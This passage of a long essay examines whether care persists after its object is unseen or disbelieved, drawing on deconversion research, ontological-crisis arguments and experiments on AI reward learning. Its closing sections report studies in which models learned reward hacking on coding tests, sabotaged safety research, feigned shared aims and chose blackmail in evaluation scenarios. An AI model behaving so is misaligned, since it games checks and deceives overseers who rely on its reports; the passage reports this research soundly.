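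Evidence about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways to do good, is even weaker. In 2018 Joey Savoie, who founds charities within the movement, described 38 acquaintances who had once given a substantial part of their money or time. By his informal judgement, more than half were much less involved about five years later. Others have tried to estimate how many members stay by tracking who keeps answering the movement's annual survey, but people can stop answering it and still give to charity.

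People leave the movement for reasons in all three categories. One member decides that its favourite charities don't work, another stops caring about strangers, and a third has children. A fourth may care as much as ever but dislike the other members.

### How concern can vanish in a moment

People sometimes withdraw concern too quickly for extinction to explain it, because extinction requires repeated disappointment. Nour Kteily and colleagues measure one kind of withdrawal, dehumanisation, by asking participants to rate groups of people from 0 to 100 on a drawing of human evolution from a stooping ape to an upright person. In *The Ascent of Man* (2015), Americans rated their own group at about 92 on average and Muslims at about 78. Dehumanisation of Arabs rose immediately after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, and people who dehumanised them more were more likely to support torture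 and violent retaliation.

Few of these participants can have believed that Muslims are a different species, and some may have used the slider to express anger. But the ratings predicted hostile attitudes even after the researchers accounted for ordinary dislike.

Byrnes's theory explains how such changes could happen quickly. The five ways of escaping sympathy in *Social drives 1* correspond to parts of the circuit described earlier. Let *f* be 1 when the brain's "thinking of a person" flag is on and 0 when it is off. The earlier formula then becomes:

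reward = *f* × *a* × *k* × *e*

*f* may stay at 0 if someone ignores the sufferer, looks at their deformities instead of their face, or sees them as an automaton. Seeing the sufferer as an enemy makes *k* negative, seeing them as unimportant shrinks *a*, and believing they are fine raises *e*.

Because the terms are multiplied together, a change in one can remove sympathy at once, without any unlearning. News of an attack could turn *k* negative in an afternoon. Sympathy could return just as quickly, perhaps when someone meets a member of the hated group and likes them.

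The incentive to look away from a suffering friend applies to all five. A slaveholder who sympathised with the people he enslaved could either free them or persuade himself that they felt little, and the second was cheaper. Other people's judgements can add to the incentive. The blogger Jai coined the phrase "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics" for the habit of blaming people who encounter a problem and don't fully solve it, but not those who never went near it. Byrnes thinks the habit develops because we learn who would help us by watching how people behave around someone in trouble, and we can't observe this in people who stay away. Staying away therefore avoids both the discomfort of sympathy and the blame for doing too little.

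The desire for approval can also keep people from looking away, but this effect should be weaker in communities that admire toughness instead of compassion.

People can suddenly lose sympathy without their values having drifted. A soldier may feel nothing for the enemy during a battle and weep for them a week later. But on Byrnes's account, if someone looked away from a group's suffering for years, their desire to help should fade for lack of reward, and the temporary loss of sympathy would become a lasting change in *w*. Testing this would require following the same people for years, and Kteily's sliders measure only the first step.

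### Do people care about the powerless?

In the debate over Turner and Pope's use of human evidence, one critic argued that people care about one another largely because they have similar amounts of power. People treat animals, which have much less power, far worse. Someone who had held absolute power since birth, and had learned to settle every conflict by destroying the other side, probably wouldn't care much about anyone. If the critic is right and AI systems become far more powerful than people, human kindness would be a poor guide to how they will treat us.

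Defenders of the human evidence agreed about the tyrant but pointed to exceptions. Parents have enormous power over small children, and most love them. Pet owners and vegans care about animals that could never retaliate. One vegan in the debate reported seeing animals as morally equal to human children, and suspected that parental instincts had extended to animals. Pope wants researchers to study these people.

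The critic offered a less encouraging possible explanation. Strong, healthy people know that they may one day be weak or ill, so they have an interest in supporting a rule that everyone has equal worth. That rule also protects people who have never had power. But how far it extends depends on how people happen to generalise it, and an AI that never expected to become weak would have no reason to adopt it.

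The studies of children weaken the claim that people naturally disregard the powerless. Many young children seem to give animals considerable weight, even though animals can offer them nothing in return except company. But the studies are also a problem for the defenders, because if most people lose much of that concern as they grow up, early care doesn't guarantee later care. The loss may even be related to power, since it happens as children become members of a society that uses animals for food. A defender can reply that some adults keep the concern, but would then need to find out what distinguishes those adults.

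Another participant questioned whether human values are stable at all, arguing that people call the stable parts of themselves their values, and that those parts are stable only because people can't rewrite their own minds. The participant's example was that people once wanted both sex and children, but when contraception let them separate the two, many kept the sex and had fewer children or none. They may later say that this was what they had valued all along. Gwern's complaint about the moral circle is similar, because people who have dropped something from the circle can always say it never belonged there.

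Turner replied with a thought experiment in which people could take pills to give themselves any values they liked, knowing what each pill would lead them to do. Almost nobody would take one that made them enjoy killing, because people judge the pill by the values they have now. This is a good answer to the idea that people would deliberately discard their deepest values as soon as they could, but it is less reassuring about smaller steps. A person might take a pill to feel less distress at the news, and then another to worry less about having taken the first. People already use alcohol and distraction to dull that distress. Values can also change without a choice, as they did for most adults who stopped caring about pigs.

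### Comparing like with like

An abandoned diet and a grandmother's lifelong love are weak evidence about whether care for inferred things is especially easy to lose. The diet seems to show that human care is fragile and the love that it is robust, but the two cases also differ in how much the carer gives up, how much social support the carer has and how often the carer sees the object of care.

A fair measure would require following the same people for years and recording *q*, *w* and *c* separately. Researchers could ask people how much they think pigs can suffer, then see how they choose when a story, like the one about the magical snowfall, tells them what to assume. To keep cost from affecting the choice, researchers could offer a free choice between two equally good meals. They would need to repeat the measurements often enough to tell real change from measurement error.

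Studies of whether care for things beyond the senses lasts would also need a comparison. If people who give up meat for the animals' sake lapse as often as those who give it up to lower their cholesterol, the lapses are evidence about diets, not about compassion. Researchers should similarly compare care for a distant stranger with care for a neighbour and with a plain sensory liking, such as a taste for coffee, over the same years and under similar pressure to give each one up. Only a faster loss of care for the stranger would be evidence that care is more fragile when its object lies beyond the senses.

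When people's moral concern has changed, the researchers should also ask them what they think of the change. Some former vegetarians would say they used to be sentimental and now see things more clearly, while others would say they got tired and their younger selves were right.

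## Losing faith: what happens to care when its object is no longer believed in

Someone who loses their faith may have loved God for 30 years before concluding that God never existed. They had never perceived God through their senses, so they knew God only through their world model, and the loss of faith is a change in that model. They are unlike a former vegetarian who has stopped caring about pigs but still believes that pigs exist.

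Deconversion, the loss of a religious faith, is a kind of natural experiment on what love of God depends on. If it depends on believing in God, it should stop guiding what people do soon after they stop believing, even if they still enjoy the hymns. If it depends on continuing reward, it should fade once the hymns, the company and the calm after prayer stop, even if they still believe. But people often lose the belief and the rewards within a few years of each other, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart.

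If God doesn't exist, the rewards believers felt came from singing, their parents' approval and the relief that followed a prayer, and never from God. Yet many believers came to love God and not just the singing. A believer would answer that God gave them those things too. From an unbeliever's point of view, though, faith resembles concern for people in 2300, because in both cases a person cares about something that has never caused them a sensation.

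### Friends who turn out to be atoms

An ontological shift can affect an object of care in at least three ways. It can redescribe the object, as when someone learns that her friends are made of atoms. It can replace the object, as when a man discovers that his pen friend of many years is really two sisters taking turns. Or it can remove the object, as when a child works out that Father Christmas does not exist.

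Turner's optimism about such shifts rests on cases where people learn a new description of something they still believe in. He observes that physicists don't stop caring about their friends when they learn quantum mechanics, and that children still care about animals after learning about cells. He contrasts them with an imaginary version of AIXI that values diamonds. This agent takes the 50 programs it considers most likely to describe the world, searches each for atoms arranged as diamond, and scores the future by how much it finds. If the evidence then favours a physics that doesn't represent atoms, the search finds nothing. Every plan scores zero, and the agent stops pursuing diamonds, even though the world contains as many as before.

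In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around a house. Its goals refer to everyday objects such as coins, so when a prankster replaces its world model with particle physics, the goals no longer receive the inputs they need and the robot crashes. Physicists may avoid this fate because they don't use physics to recognise their friends. Wei Dai suggests that people keep their everyday model and their values unchanged, and add a few rules for consulting physics when it helps. That works for now, but it may fail if people can one day copy or merge their minds, because the everyday model doesn't specify which of a thousand copies is your friend.

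Physicists also keep seeing their friends after learning to describe them in terms of physics. Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that people who face a strange new case keep consulting their social instincts until they know how they feel about it. An AI without such instincts might replace a confused old concept with a new one that starts with no value, which would leave it indifferent to whatever it used to protect. If Byrnes is right, people handle redescription well partly because the friend is still there to trigger those instincts. Their success is therefore weak evidence about what people do when they stop believing the friend exists.

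### What would satisfy someone who loves ghosts?

Before an agent can pursue an old goal in a new world model, it has to translate the goal. de Blanc (2011) proposed a way to do this in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Let *U* be the agent's utility function over states of its old model. A function φ matches each state *x* of the new model with one or more states of the old one, and the agent gives *x* the value *U*(φ(*x*)), averaged if there are several matches. A program searches for the φ that makes the two models agree best. If you translate a state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, you should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar sensations.

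De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four positions. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It assigns a value of 1 to being at the right end and 0 to being anywhere else. Then it learns that there are five positions. The program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and the new middle position about equally with each of the two old middle positions. The right end therefore kept its value of 1 and everywhere else stayed at 0, as most people would expect.

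Wentworth's example in *The Pointers Problem* is harder, because the object of care has no counterpart in the real world. Someone wants it to be true that ghosts are happy, rather than merely to believe it. Wentworth asks what an AI trying to help this person should do if there are no ghosts.

When a person stops believing in ghosts, what happens to their care for ghosts depends on exactly what they value. If they value the total happiness of all ghosts, the total is 0 whatever anyone does, so it no longer affects any decision. If they value the average, it is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. If they want the world to contain happy ghosts, their wish is unmet, and they might ask an AI to create some. A person who leaves out food for a ghost has probably never had to decide which of these they value.

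De Blanc's method could produce an odder result, because φ has to match every state of the new model with something in the old one. Suppose the person used to take a quiet house as the sign of a contented ghost. A house with no ghost and well-oiled hinges is just as quiet, so the method may match it with the contented ghost, and the person would go on oiling the hinges. They would then be pursuing only a sensory proxy for what they used to care about. A former believer using the same method might go on seeking the calm that used to follow prayer, which few believers would recognise as loving God. De Blanc presented the method as a first attempt and suggested studying how people reinterpret their values in such cases.

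People disagree about whether losing faith is an ontological crisis. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological crisis* calls it a clear example and says the person would go through a deep crisis while reconstructing their preferences. Wei Dai thinks it is a mild crisis at most, because a world that contains gods, oneself, other people and inanimate matter is not very different from the same world without gods, and both differ enormously from a world of particles.

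A commenter on Wei Dai's post wrote that it seems much harder to learn that something you care about isn't real than to learn that it isn't fundamental. Another considered a believer whose only moral principle is to do what God wants. If this person stops believing in God, only one item in their model of the world changes, but they are left with no moral principles. Wei Dai doubted that such people exist, since believers often break what they take to be God's commands. He suspected that pleasing God is only one of their many concerns, in which case they can fall back on the others if they lose their faith.

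Wei Dai is measuring how much of a person's world model changes, while the commenters are measuring how much of what the person cares about is lost with it. A small change to the world model can take away much of what a person cares about, as when someone loses a single friend. Research on people who have left their faith could show how much believers lose.

### Leaving a religion and ceasing to believe

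Many people have left the religion they were raised in. According to Hinduism Today's *Why do some people stay in their religion and others leave?* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 35 percent of American adults no longer identify with their childhood religion, including 20 percent who now have none. DeRose (2025), in *Globally, many adults no longer practice the faith they were raised in*, reports that in a Pew survey of nearly 80,000 people in 36 countries, the proportion who had changed or left their religion was 50 percent in South Korea, 40 percent in Spain and 38 percent in Canada. The long decline of religion in the United States has paused, but Cooperman (2026), in *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, finds no clear evidence that people born in any particular period have recently become more religious.

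These figures count changes in religious identity. *Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions* (Lesage, Starr and Miner, 2025) explains that Pew compares the religion people say they grew up in with the one they say they have now. A woman who stopped believing years ago but still calls herself a Catholic therefore counts as having stayed, while a man who prays every night but says his religion is "nothing in particular" counts as having left.

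In *Deconversion*, the psychologist Heinz Streib (2012) uses an international survey from 2008 to separate these groups. He reports that 11.4 percent of Americans had given up their childhood religion without adopting another. Only 3.7 percent had made what he calls a secular exit, meaning they had also stopped believing in God and considered themselves neither religious nor spiritual. In Germany the figures were 14.0 and 9.4 percent. About a third of the Americans who had left religion, and two-thirds of the Germans, had therefore lost the object of their faith as well as their religious affiliation.

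Streib and colleagues have also interviewed people who left religious groups. Universität Bielefeld's *The Bielefeld-Based Cross-Cultural Study on Deconversion* summarises their work, which began in 2002 and led to books in 2009 and 2022. In the first study, 129 leavers in Germany or the United States filled in questionnaires, as did 1,067 members of the groups they had left. The researchers interviewed 100 of the leavers. Most leavers had not joined another group. Among those, 59 percent of the Germans and 36 percent of the Americans wanted to live without religion, while 38 percent of the Germans and 40 percent of the Americans still practised in private. The rest felt drawn to new beliefs.

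The researchers identified four typical stories. Some people grew up in a religion that felt confining and left it when young to make their own choices. Others had converted to a strict group and either left it bitterly, sometimes after decades, or were expelled. A third kind left a mainstream church that asked too little of them and usually joined a stricter one, and a fourth had spent their lives trying one tradition after another. Someone could fit almost any of these stories without ever doubting that God exists. Most people in research on leaving religion have therefore not stopped believing in something they loved, and the averages combine them with those who have.

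### Does belief go first, or belonging?

In Pew Research Center's *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, about half of the Americans who left their childhood religion and now have none said they left because they stopped believing. That supports the idea that care for God depends on the world model. But Christian notes in *Pew report reveals why some Americans, including Catholics, leave their childhood faith* that most people who leave do so by the age of 30, so many respondents were recalling decisions from decades earlier. Some may also have cited lost belief because it is a more dignified reason than boredom or a personal quarrel.

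It is better to question people before they leave their religion. Chen and Streib (2026), in *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, combined two decades of data on 4,451 people in Germany and the United States, and followed 502 of them over time. They compared people who left the religion they grew up in with people who stayed, using measurements from about eight years before and eight years after. Before leaving, those who left were less convinced that their religion's texts and teachings were true, and considered themselves less religious. They also had poorer relationships with others and were less outgoing.

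Weak belief and weak social ties both came before leaving, and neither clearly came first. Someone who doubted the teachings eight years before leaving may already have lost most of their faith, for reasons the study couldn't observe. The questions about relationships covered other people in general, so they don't show whether someone had friends at church. Belief and belonging also influence each other, since it is easier to believe something when everyone you like believes it too.

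People who lose either God or the congregation, but not both, are more informative. Those who go on practising in private have kept God but given up the congregation's singing and approval. One couple in the German research, Gudrun and Werner, were attending a charismatic church in 2003. Ten years later they had left it but still read the Bible, according to the John Templeton Foundation's *Faith journeys are fluid*. Their faith evidently didn't depend on that church's rewards, but it may have depended on other rewards, since reading and prayer can be comforting and Gudrun also went to a women's Bible study group.

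Care for God can also weaken before belief does. The John Templeton Foundation's *Here's how religion imprints us even when we walk away* describes psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren's work on the different ways people leave religion. Some stop believing in a higher power, while others want to believe but feel no emotional connection to one. The second experience looks like extinction, since years of prayer have brought no sense of a reply. Others leave because of how fellow believers behave. Some Americans, for example, stopped calling themselves evangelicals after the 2016 election but did not necessarily stop believing in God.

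The most useful people to study would be those who stop believing but stay in their religious community. A pastor who privately becomes an atheist but keeps the job still has the rewards of hymns, friends and the congregation's respect. If reward maintains love of God, the pastor should go on feeling something like it during services. If the love depends on a world model that includes God, the pastor should come to feel that they are only acting. Researchers would have to recruit pastors who still believed, and those who later lost their faith would have to be willing to say so.

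### Missing someone who was never there

Suppose *q* is now the probability that someone gives to God's existence, and *w* is how much they care about God. Their devotion influences their actions in proportion to *w* × *q*. When *q* falls to zero, they have no reason to pray for God's sake, however large *w* is. A former believer who has stopped praying may therefore care as much as ever, in the sense that they would be overjoyed to learn that God exists. Researchers could ask former believers about this directly, but without their answers, grief is the best available sign that they still care.

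Grupa and Zarzycka (2025), in *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, interviewed five people aged 15 to 18 who had left the Catholic Church between 10 and 35 months earlier. The teenagers described missing the closeness to God they had once felt, and the meaning and security that came with it. Some also felt relief. One said that one day he was happy to be free and the next he wondered whether he had made a huge mistake.

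These teenagers mostly missed what God had given them, but this doesn't show that they had never loved God for God's own sake. Even a completely selfless love would look self-centred once the believer decided that God had never existed. The parent of a missing child can still worry about how the child is, but someone who decides that God never existed has nobody to worry about or mourn, and so can be sad only about their own loss.

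All five also described being afraid at first, of hell, God's punishment or other people's judgment. For most of them the fear faded. One recalled noticing that "nothing terrible happened in my life", and conditioned fear weakens in much the same way when the expected punishment never comes. Fear of God and love of God may therefore end differently even in the same person. Someone who obeyed God only to avoid hell was like the landlord who wants happy tenants for the rent. Relief at leaving is evidence about obedience out of fear and about duties the person had never liked, but it doesn't show that they felt no love.

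Grupa and Zarzycka followed the interviews with a survey of Polish students, 268 of whom completed three questionnaires six months apart. Students who were moving away from religion were more anxious, especially if it had been central to their lives. The correlation between anxiety and moving away fell from 0.31 in the first questionnaire to 0.19 in the third, which Grupa and Zarzycka take as a sign that people adapt. But their statistical test of this decline was inconclusive, and the data may be unreliable. The anxiety scale measures a lasting tendency to worry, yet students' scores on the first two questionnaires correlated at only 0.13. Either the students' anxiety changed almost completely in six months, or there was an error in measuring it or in matching up their answers.

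Much of the pain of leaving has to do with other people. Björkmark, Nynäs and Koskinen (2021), in *Living Between Two Different Worlds*, interviewed 18 people in Finland who had left religious groups that demand a great deal of their members, and who described fear, guilt, sorrow and loss. *Grieving the Living* describes six British former Jehovah's Witnesses whose friends and relatives in the faith were shunning them. They were grieving for family members who were alive but refused to speak to them. One of the six, John, objected that the organisation's way of life was "not what I believe worship to God should be like", which suggests he had not given up on God.

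Streib's team found signs of a mild crisis, such as lower self-acceptance, among the Germans who had left but not among the Americans. In both countries, those who had left scored higher than members on autonomy and personal growth. If losing God usually meant losing the centre of one's values, we would expect more damage, so the averages support Wei Dai's view. But these averages include many people who still believed. The later finding that people who leave were less religious beforehand also suggests that those who loved God most are the least likely to be in the sample.

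### Feelings that outlast belief

Byrnes's theory of compassion predicts that a former believer could be certain that God doesn't exist and still feel watched. If the brain's detector for other people learns only when they are present, a detector that had come to react to God would have no chance to unlearn that reaction, because God is never present to the senses.

An experiment described in the World Economic Forum's *Religion may alter your psychology, even if you're a non-believer* (2017) seems to fit. Participants dared God aloud to do terrible things while researchers measured how much they sweated. Nonbelievers sweated as much as believers. In a companion study, equally nasty wishes that didn't mention God, such as "I wish my parents would drown", had much less effect, so the nonbelievers weren't just upset by the content.

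But a nonbeliever may never have believed, and the article suggests that the reaction comes from living in a culture that keeps repeating that God exists. Macquarie University's *Atheists have a soft spot for God, new study shows* makes this more plausible. It reports that even atheists intuitively favoured religious belief in a study of eight relatively secular countries, including Sweden, Japan and Vietnam. In people who were never religious, such feelings can't come from a lost faith, so to test Byrnes's prediction, researchers would have to compare former believers with people from the same town who never believed.

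### Where the care goes

Some people's care for God seems simply to end. The Polish teenagers gradually became indifferent to religion, and the painful emptiness eased.

For others, care may move to a new object. In the first Bielefeld study, 64 percent of the Americans who had left a group called themselves more spiritual than religious, compared with 37 percent of members. Among the Germans, the figures were 37 and 18 percent. We can't tell from this label what they now care about. If a woman who used to love God now feels the same way about the sea, she may have transferred her love to a new object, or what she felt may always have been awe, which both God and the sea can inspire. She could help settle the question by saying whether she thinks she was wrong about what she loved or only about what to call it.

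The best-studied possibility is that care for God leaves behind habits and values. In *Religious residue* (2021), Van Tongeren and colleagues compared religious, formerly religious and never religious people. Their first study covered 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, 21 percent of whom were formerly religious, according to Young's *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (2020). In all three places, religious people rated themselves as the most helpful and the most concerned that everyone in a group should do well, followed by former believers and then people who had never been religious.

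A second study, with 1,626 people from the same places, also measured behaviour. Participants could give part of their payment to Save the Children, and the three groups ranked in the same order by how much they gave. They could also volunteer to spend 5 to 15 minutes on another survey. Among those who agreed, religious people offered more time than either of the other groups. Former believers therefore differed from people who had never been religious in the money they gave, but apparently not in the time they offered. Young adds that the researchers asked everyone about religion first, which may have reminded current and former believers that they were supposed to be generous.

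The order of the three groups has another explanation. Chen and Streib found that people who leave were less religious than others long before they left. Suppose devout people give $10, lukewarm believers $7 and people with no religion $5, and that nobody's giving changes. If only the lukewarm leave, former believers will give $7, which puts them between the other two groups. The order therefore doesn't show that religion made them generous or that leaving made them less so.

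The third study used annual surveys to follow 31,604 New Zealanders over time. It found that people were much more likely to leave their religion and continue volunteering than to leave and stop. But most volunteers continue from one year to the next whatever they believe. If a fifth of all volunteers stopped each year, regardless of faith, four times as many of those who left religion would continue as would stop. Testing whether losing faith matters requires comparing leavers with volunteers who kept their religion over the same year. If leavers stopped no more often, volunteering would not seem to depend on continued belief.

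The residue may also wear off. *Tides of Religion* (2025), a report from Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Mormon church, says that charitable giving weakens the longer people spend outside a faith, as do loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and concern for purity. Although the university has an interest in this conclusion, we would expect such a decline if congregations had been rewarding these habits. We would also expect it if people gradually picked up the norms of their new friends.

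A lasting residue would show that a value can outlive the belief that once justified it, though not that love of God does, since the studies measured how people treat one another. A man who began feeding the hungry because God commanded it, and who continues after losing his faith, may have come to care about the hungry after years of seeing them eat, as Turner would expect. He may also just be continuing out of habit, or still be obeying in a way. One participant in the discussion of Wei Dai's post suggested that a former believer could replace "do what God wants" with "do what God would want, if God existed". A man who followed that rule would stop if a scholar convinced him that the God of his childhood had never asked him to feed the hungry, whereas a man who cared about them would continue.

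## What reward training attaches to in artificial systems

Experiments on artificial learners are the most direct test of the argument's last premise, that whatever produced care in people could produce it in other learners. Researchers can train the same system several times, changing only the reward or the setting, and then put it in a situation where the thing they rewarded no longer comes with its usual signs. They can't do this with people. A man who goes on feeding the hungry after losing his faith may care about them or may still be obeying God, and nobody can raise him again with different rewards to find out.

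### Coins and cheese

The best-known experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded them only for getting it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

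Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new setting, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. The reward was correct, but during training "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same amount, like the smile and the belief in the earlier calculation, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, though nothing in its rewards favoured colour over shape. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which took a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, although the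 spare keys were useless. Keys had been only a means to reward, but now they guided behaviour even without it. If people learn in the same way, a landlord who at first wants happy tenants for the sake of the rent might end up wanting them to be happy regardless of the rent. But the agents may simply have had a habit of picking up keys, and their behaviour doesn't show whether they had come to want the keys themselves.

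Agents went for the coin far more often when just 2 percent of their training levels had a randomly placed one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. The levels with unusual coin positions serve the same purpose as the sapphires and chairs in Turner's diamond story.

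Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of these misgeneralising agents, a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right corner. The team, which included Turner, tested the network on about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, each with a fork where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71 percent of them. Three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice 82 percent of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the team had accounted for the number of steps, so the network seems more likely to go to the cheese when it is visibly close, as shard theory would predict.

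About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids that correspond roughly to the layout of the maze. The team found 11 grids that were active wherever the cheese was. They replaced the activity in these grids with activity from a maze whose cheese was somewhere else, and the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the replacement activity came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11 percent. Raising one of the 32,768 values at this stage often sent the network to a spot the team chose. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more effectively, so the network probably has other cheese-tracking circuits that the team didn't find.

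The network therefore had an internal signal for the cheese that affected where it went, in addition to a habit of going up and right. But both the cheese and the coin are visible on the screen, so these experiments show only which visible thing a reward attaches to. To find out whether a reward can attach to something the network has to infer, researchers could hide the cheese and leave clues to its position.

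### When a proxy survives training

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when training fails to remove a proxy, such as heading for the corner where the cheese usually is. Suppose the best possible score on any level is 1, and training stops once an agent's average score is within 0.01 of the best possible average. If the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 200, an agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 1/200, or 0.005, on average. That loss is within the margin, so training can end with the agent still ignoring the cheese.

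Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese then meets more and more levels where ignoring it lowers its score. They proved that an agent trained to within 0.01 of the best result against a perfect adversary will also be within 0.01 of the best score on any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. In their experiments, existing approximations to this method reduced goal misgeneralisation but didn't always prevent it.

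The proof assumes the reward is correct in the unusual levels. That is reasonable for cheese, because the designers know where they put it, but not for the webcam that rewards contented faces. Extra cases where the face doesn't match the feeling would only teach that system to value faces.

In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on the usual levels continued learning in levels where the coin was in a different place, without any information about reward there, and it learned to go for the coin. A learner may therefore be able to work out an ambiguous goal by itself, at least when there are only a few candidates.

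### Learners that start with the concept

The game-playing agents had to learn to recognise coins and walls while reward was already shaping them, whereas language models first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that language models must understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, and that this makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. Natural selection could not shape human motives around the concept of reproductive fitness in this way, because people had no such concept until recently.

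Carlsmith adds that an AI can know what honesty means without caring about it. People with psychopathy show that humans can do this too. So the argument makes it plausible that reward could strengthen the concept of honesty in a language model, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Rewarding good conduct in conversations about health

In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested how far the effects of rewarding good conduct would spread. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they used a language model to write realistic conversations that each called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial the assistant cited. A good answer withdraws the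 claim and offers only evidence the user can check.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary reinforcement tasks and another with the same amount of computing power, but with 5 percent of the data replaced by these conversations. They compared the models on 53 tests of alignment, safety and health advice that other people had designed or that OpenAI already used. The second model did better on 44 tests and significantly worse on three. Its scores were an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53.

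A model whose special training conversations were all about health beat the ordinary model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and 14 of these improvements were statistically significant. On impossible coding problems, which can lead a model to cheat, its alignment score rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.60 to 0.66.

To check whether the model had learned from the conversations alone, regardless of the reward, the researchers trained another model on the full set of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for the traits had improved on seven. This shows more clearly than any of the human cases can that the reward made the difference.

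A narrow habit, such as telling people to see a doctor, couldn't explain why a model cheats less at coding. The model trained on all the traits refused 24 percent of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13 percent for the ordinary model, so a habit of refusing might explain some of the results. But even among questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests.

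It is harder to tell whether reward strengthened a concept like honesty or one like "what a careful grader would approve of". Both fit the rewards, and the tests don't easily separate them because they also grade what a model writes or does. The coding result is some evidence against a simple desire for high scores, since a model that wanted to pass the tests would have cheated more. The model also did better on 14 of 16 tests drawn from real users' conversations, where it had less reason to suspect it was being graded, but the average gain on those tests was only 3.6 points.

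A better test would put a known mistake in the grading. Suppose the criteria for some conversations gave credit for a drug dose that the model could already identify as dangerous. If reward had strengthened concern for patients, the model should at first resist giving that dose, even if that lowered its score. As Wentworth argued about the diamond story, long training with a consistent mistake might still teach it to follow the graders.

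### Does the good conduct last?

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training by starting health and mental-health conversations with an instruction to play a bad medical adviser. The ordinary model's average score fell from 0.40 to 0.14, and the trait-trained model's from 0.46 to 0.34. An instruction to be a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the training hadn't made the trait-trained model less responsive to instructions in general.

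In another test, the researchers trained both the trait-trained model and the comparison model to give bad medical advice. On one health test, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.31 and the comparison model's by 0.35. The gap was much larger on a general set of alignment questions, where the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.07 and the comparison model's by 0.46. The researchers acknowledge that any long course of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, because the comparison model had received none.

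These tests resemble tempting or corrupting a person more than leaving them alone. To test the counterpart of extinction, researchers would keep training the model on ordinary tasks, stop rewarding the traits, and measure how long they lasted.

### How cheating spreads

Bad conduct can spread in the same way. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported on models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks (called reward hacking), for instance by getting a program through its tests without solving the problem. Around the time the models learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. They tried to sabotage safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their trainers' aims. When the researchers added a prompt during training that described the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but the broader misbehaviour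 didn't appear.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters that anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so honest solutions failed, and hinted at ways to cheat, such as making the program exit before the tests ran. Runs that learned to cheat ended up cheating almost every time. Jose and Stastny then measured misconduct on ten scales. In one scenario, for example, the model could blackmail someone to stop a new system for monitoring AI, and in another it could frame a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. The researchers repeated the training with a prompt that included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models cheated too, but their misconduct scores were close to those of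 models that had never learned to cheat. (Another group, at the UK's AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models it tested.)

The models cheated and were rewarded in much the same way with and without the prompt, but they learned different lessons. Turner's account predicts this, because it holds that reward strengthens whatever the learner was thinking when it acted. A child who wins at poker by bluffing has practised deception in a game where everyone expects it, and doesn't usually go on to deceive their friends. A model that cheats against its instructions may strengthen something like "I am the kind of system that breaks rules", while one that cheats with permission may strengthen something like "I do what this task allows".

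Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same idea before the training began, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents couldn't override the link between cheating and bad character that the model had learned from its original training text. When they used documents to create a new link between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, learning to cheat did shift the model's moral reasoning in that direction.

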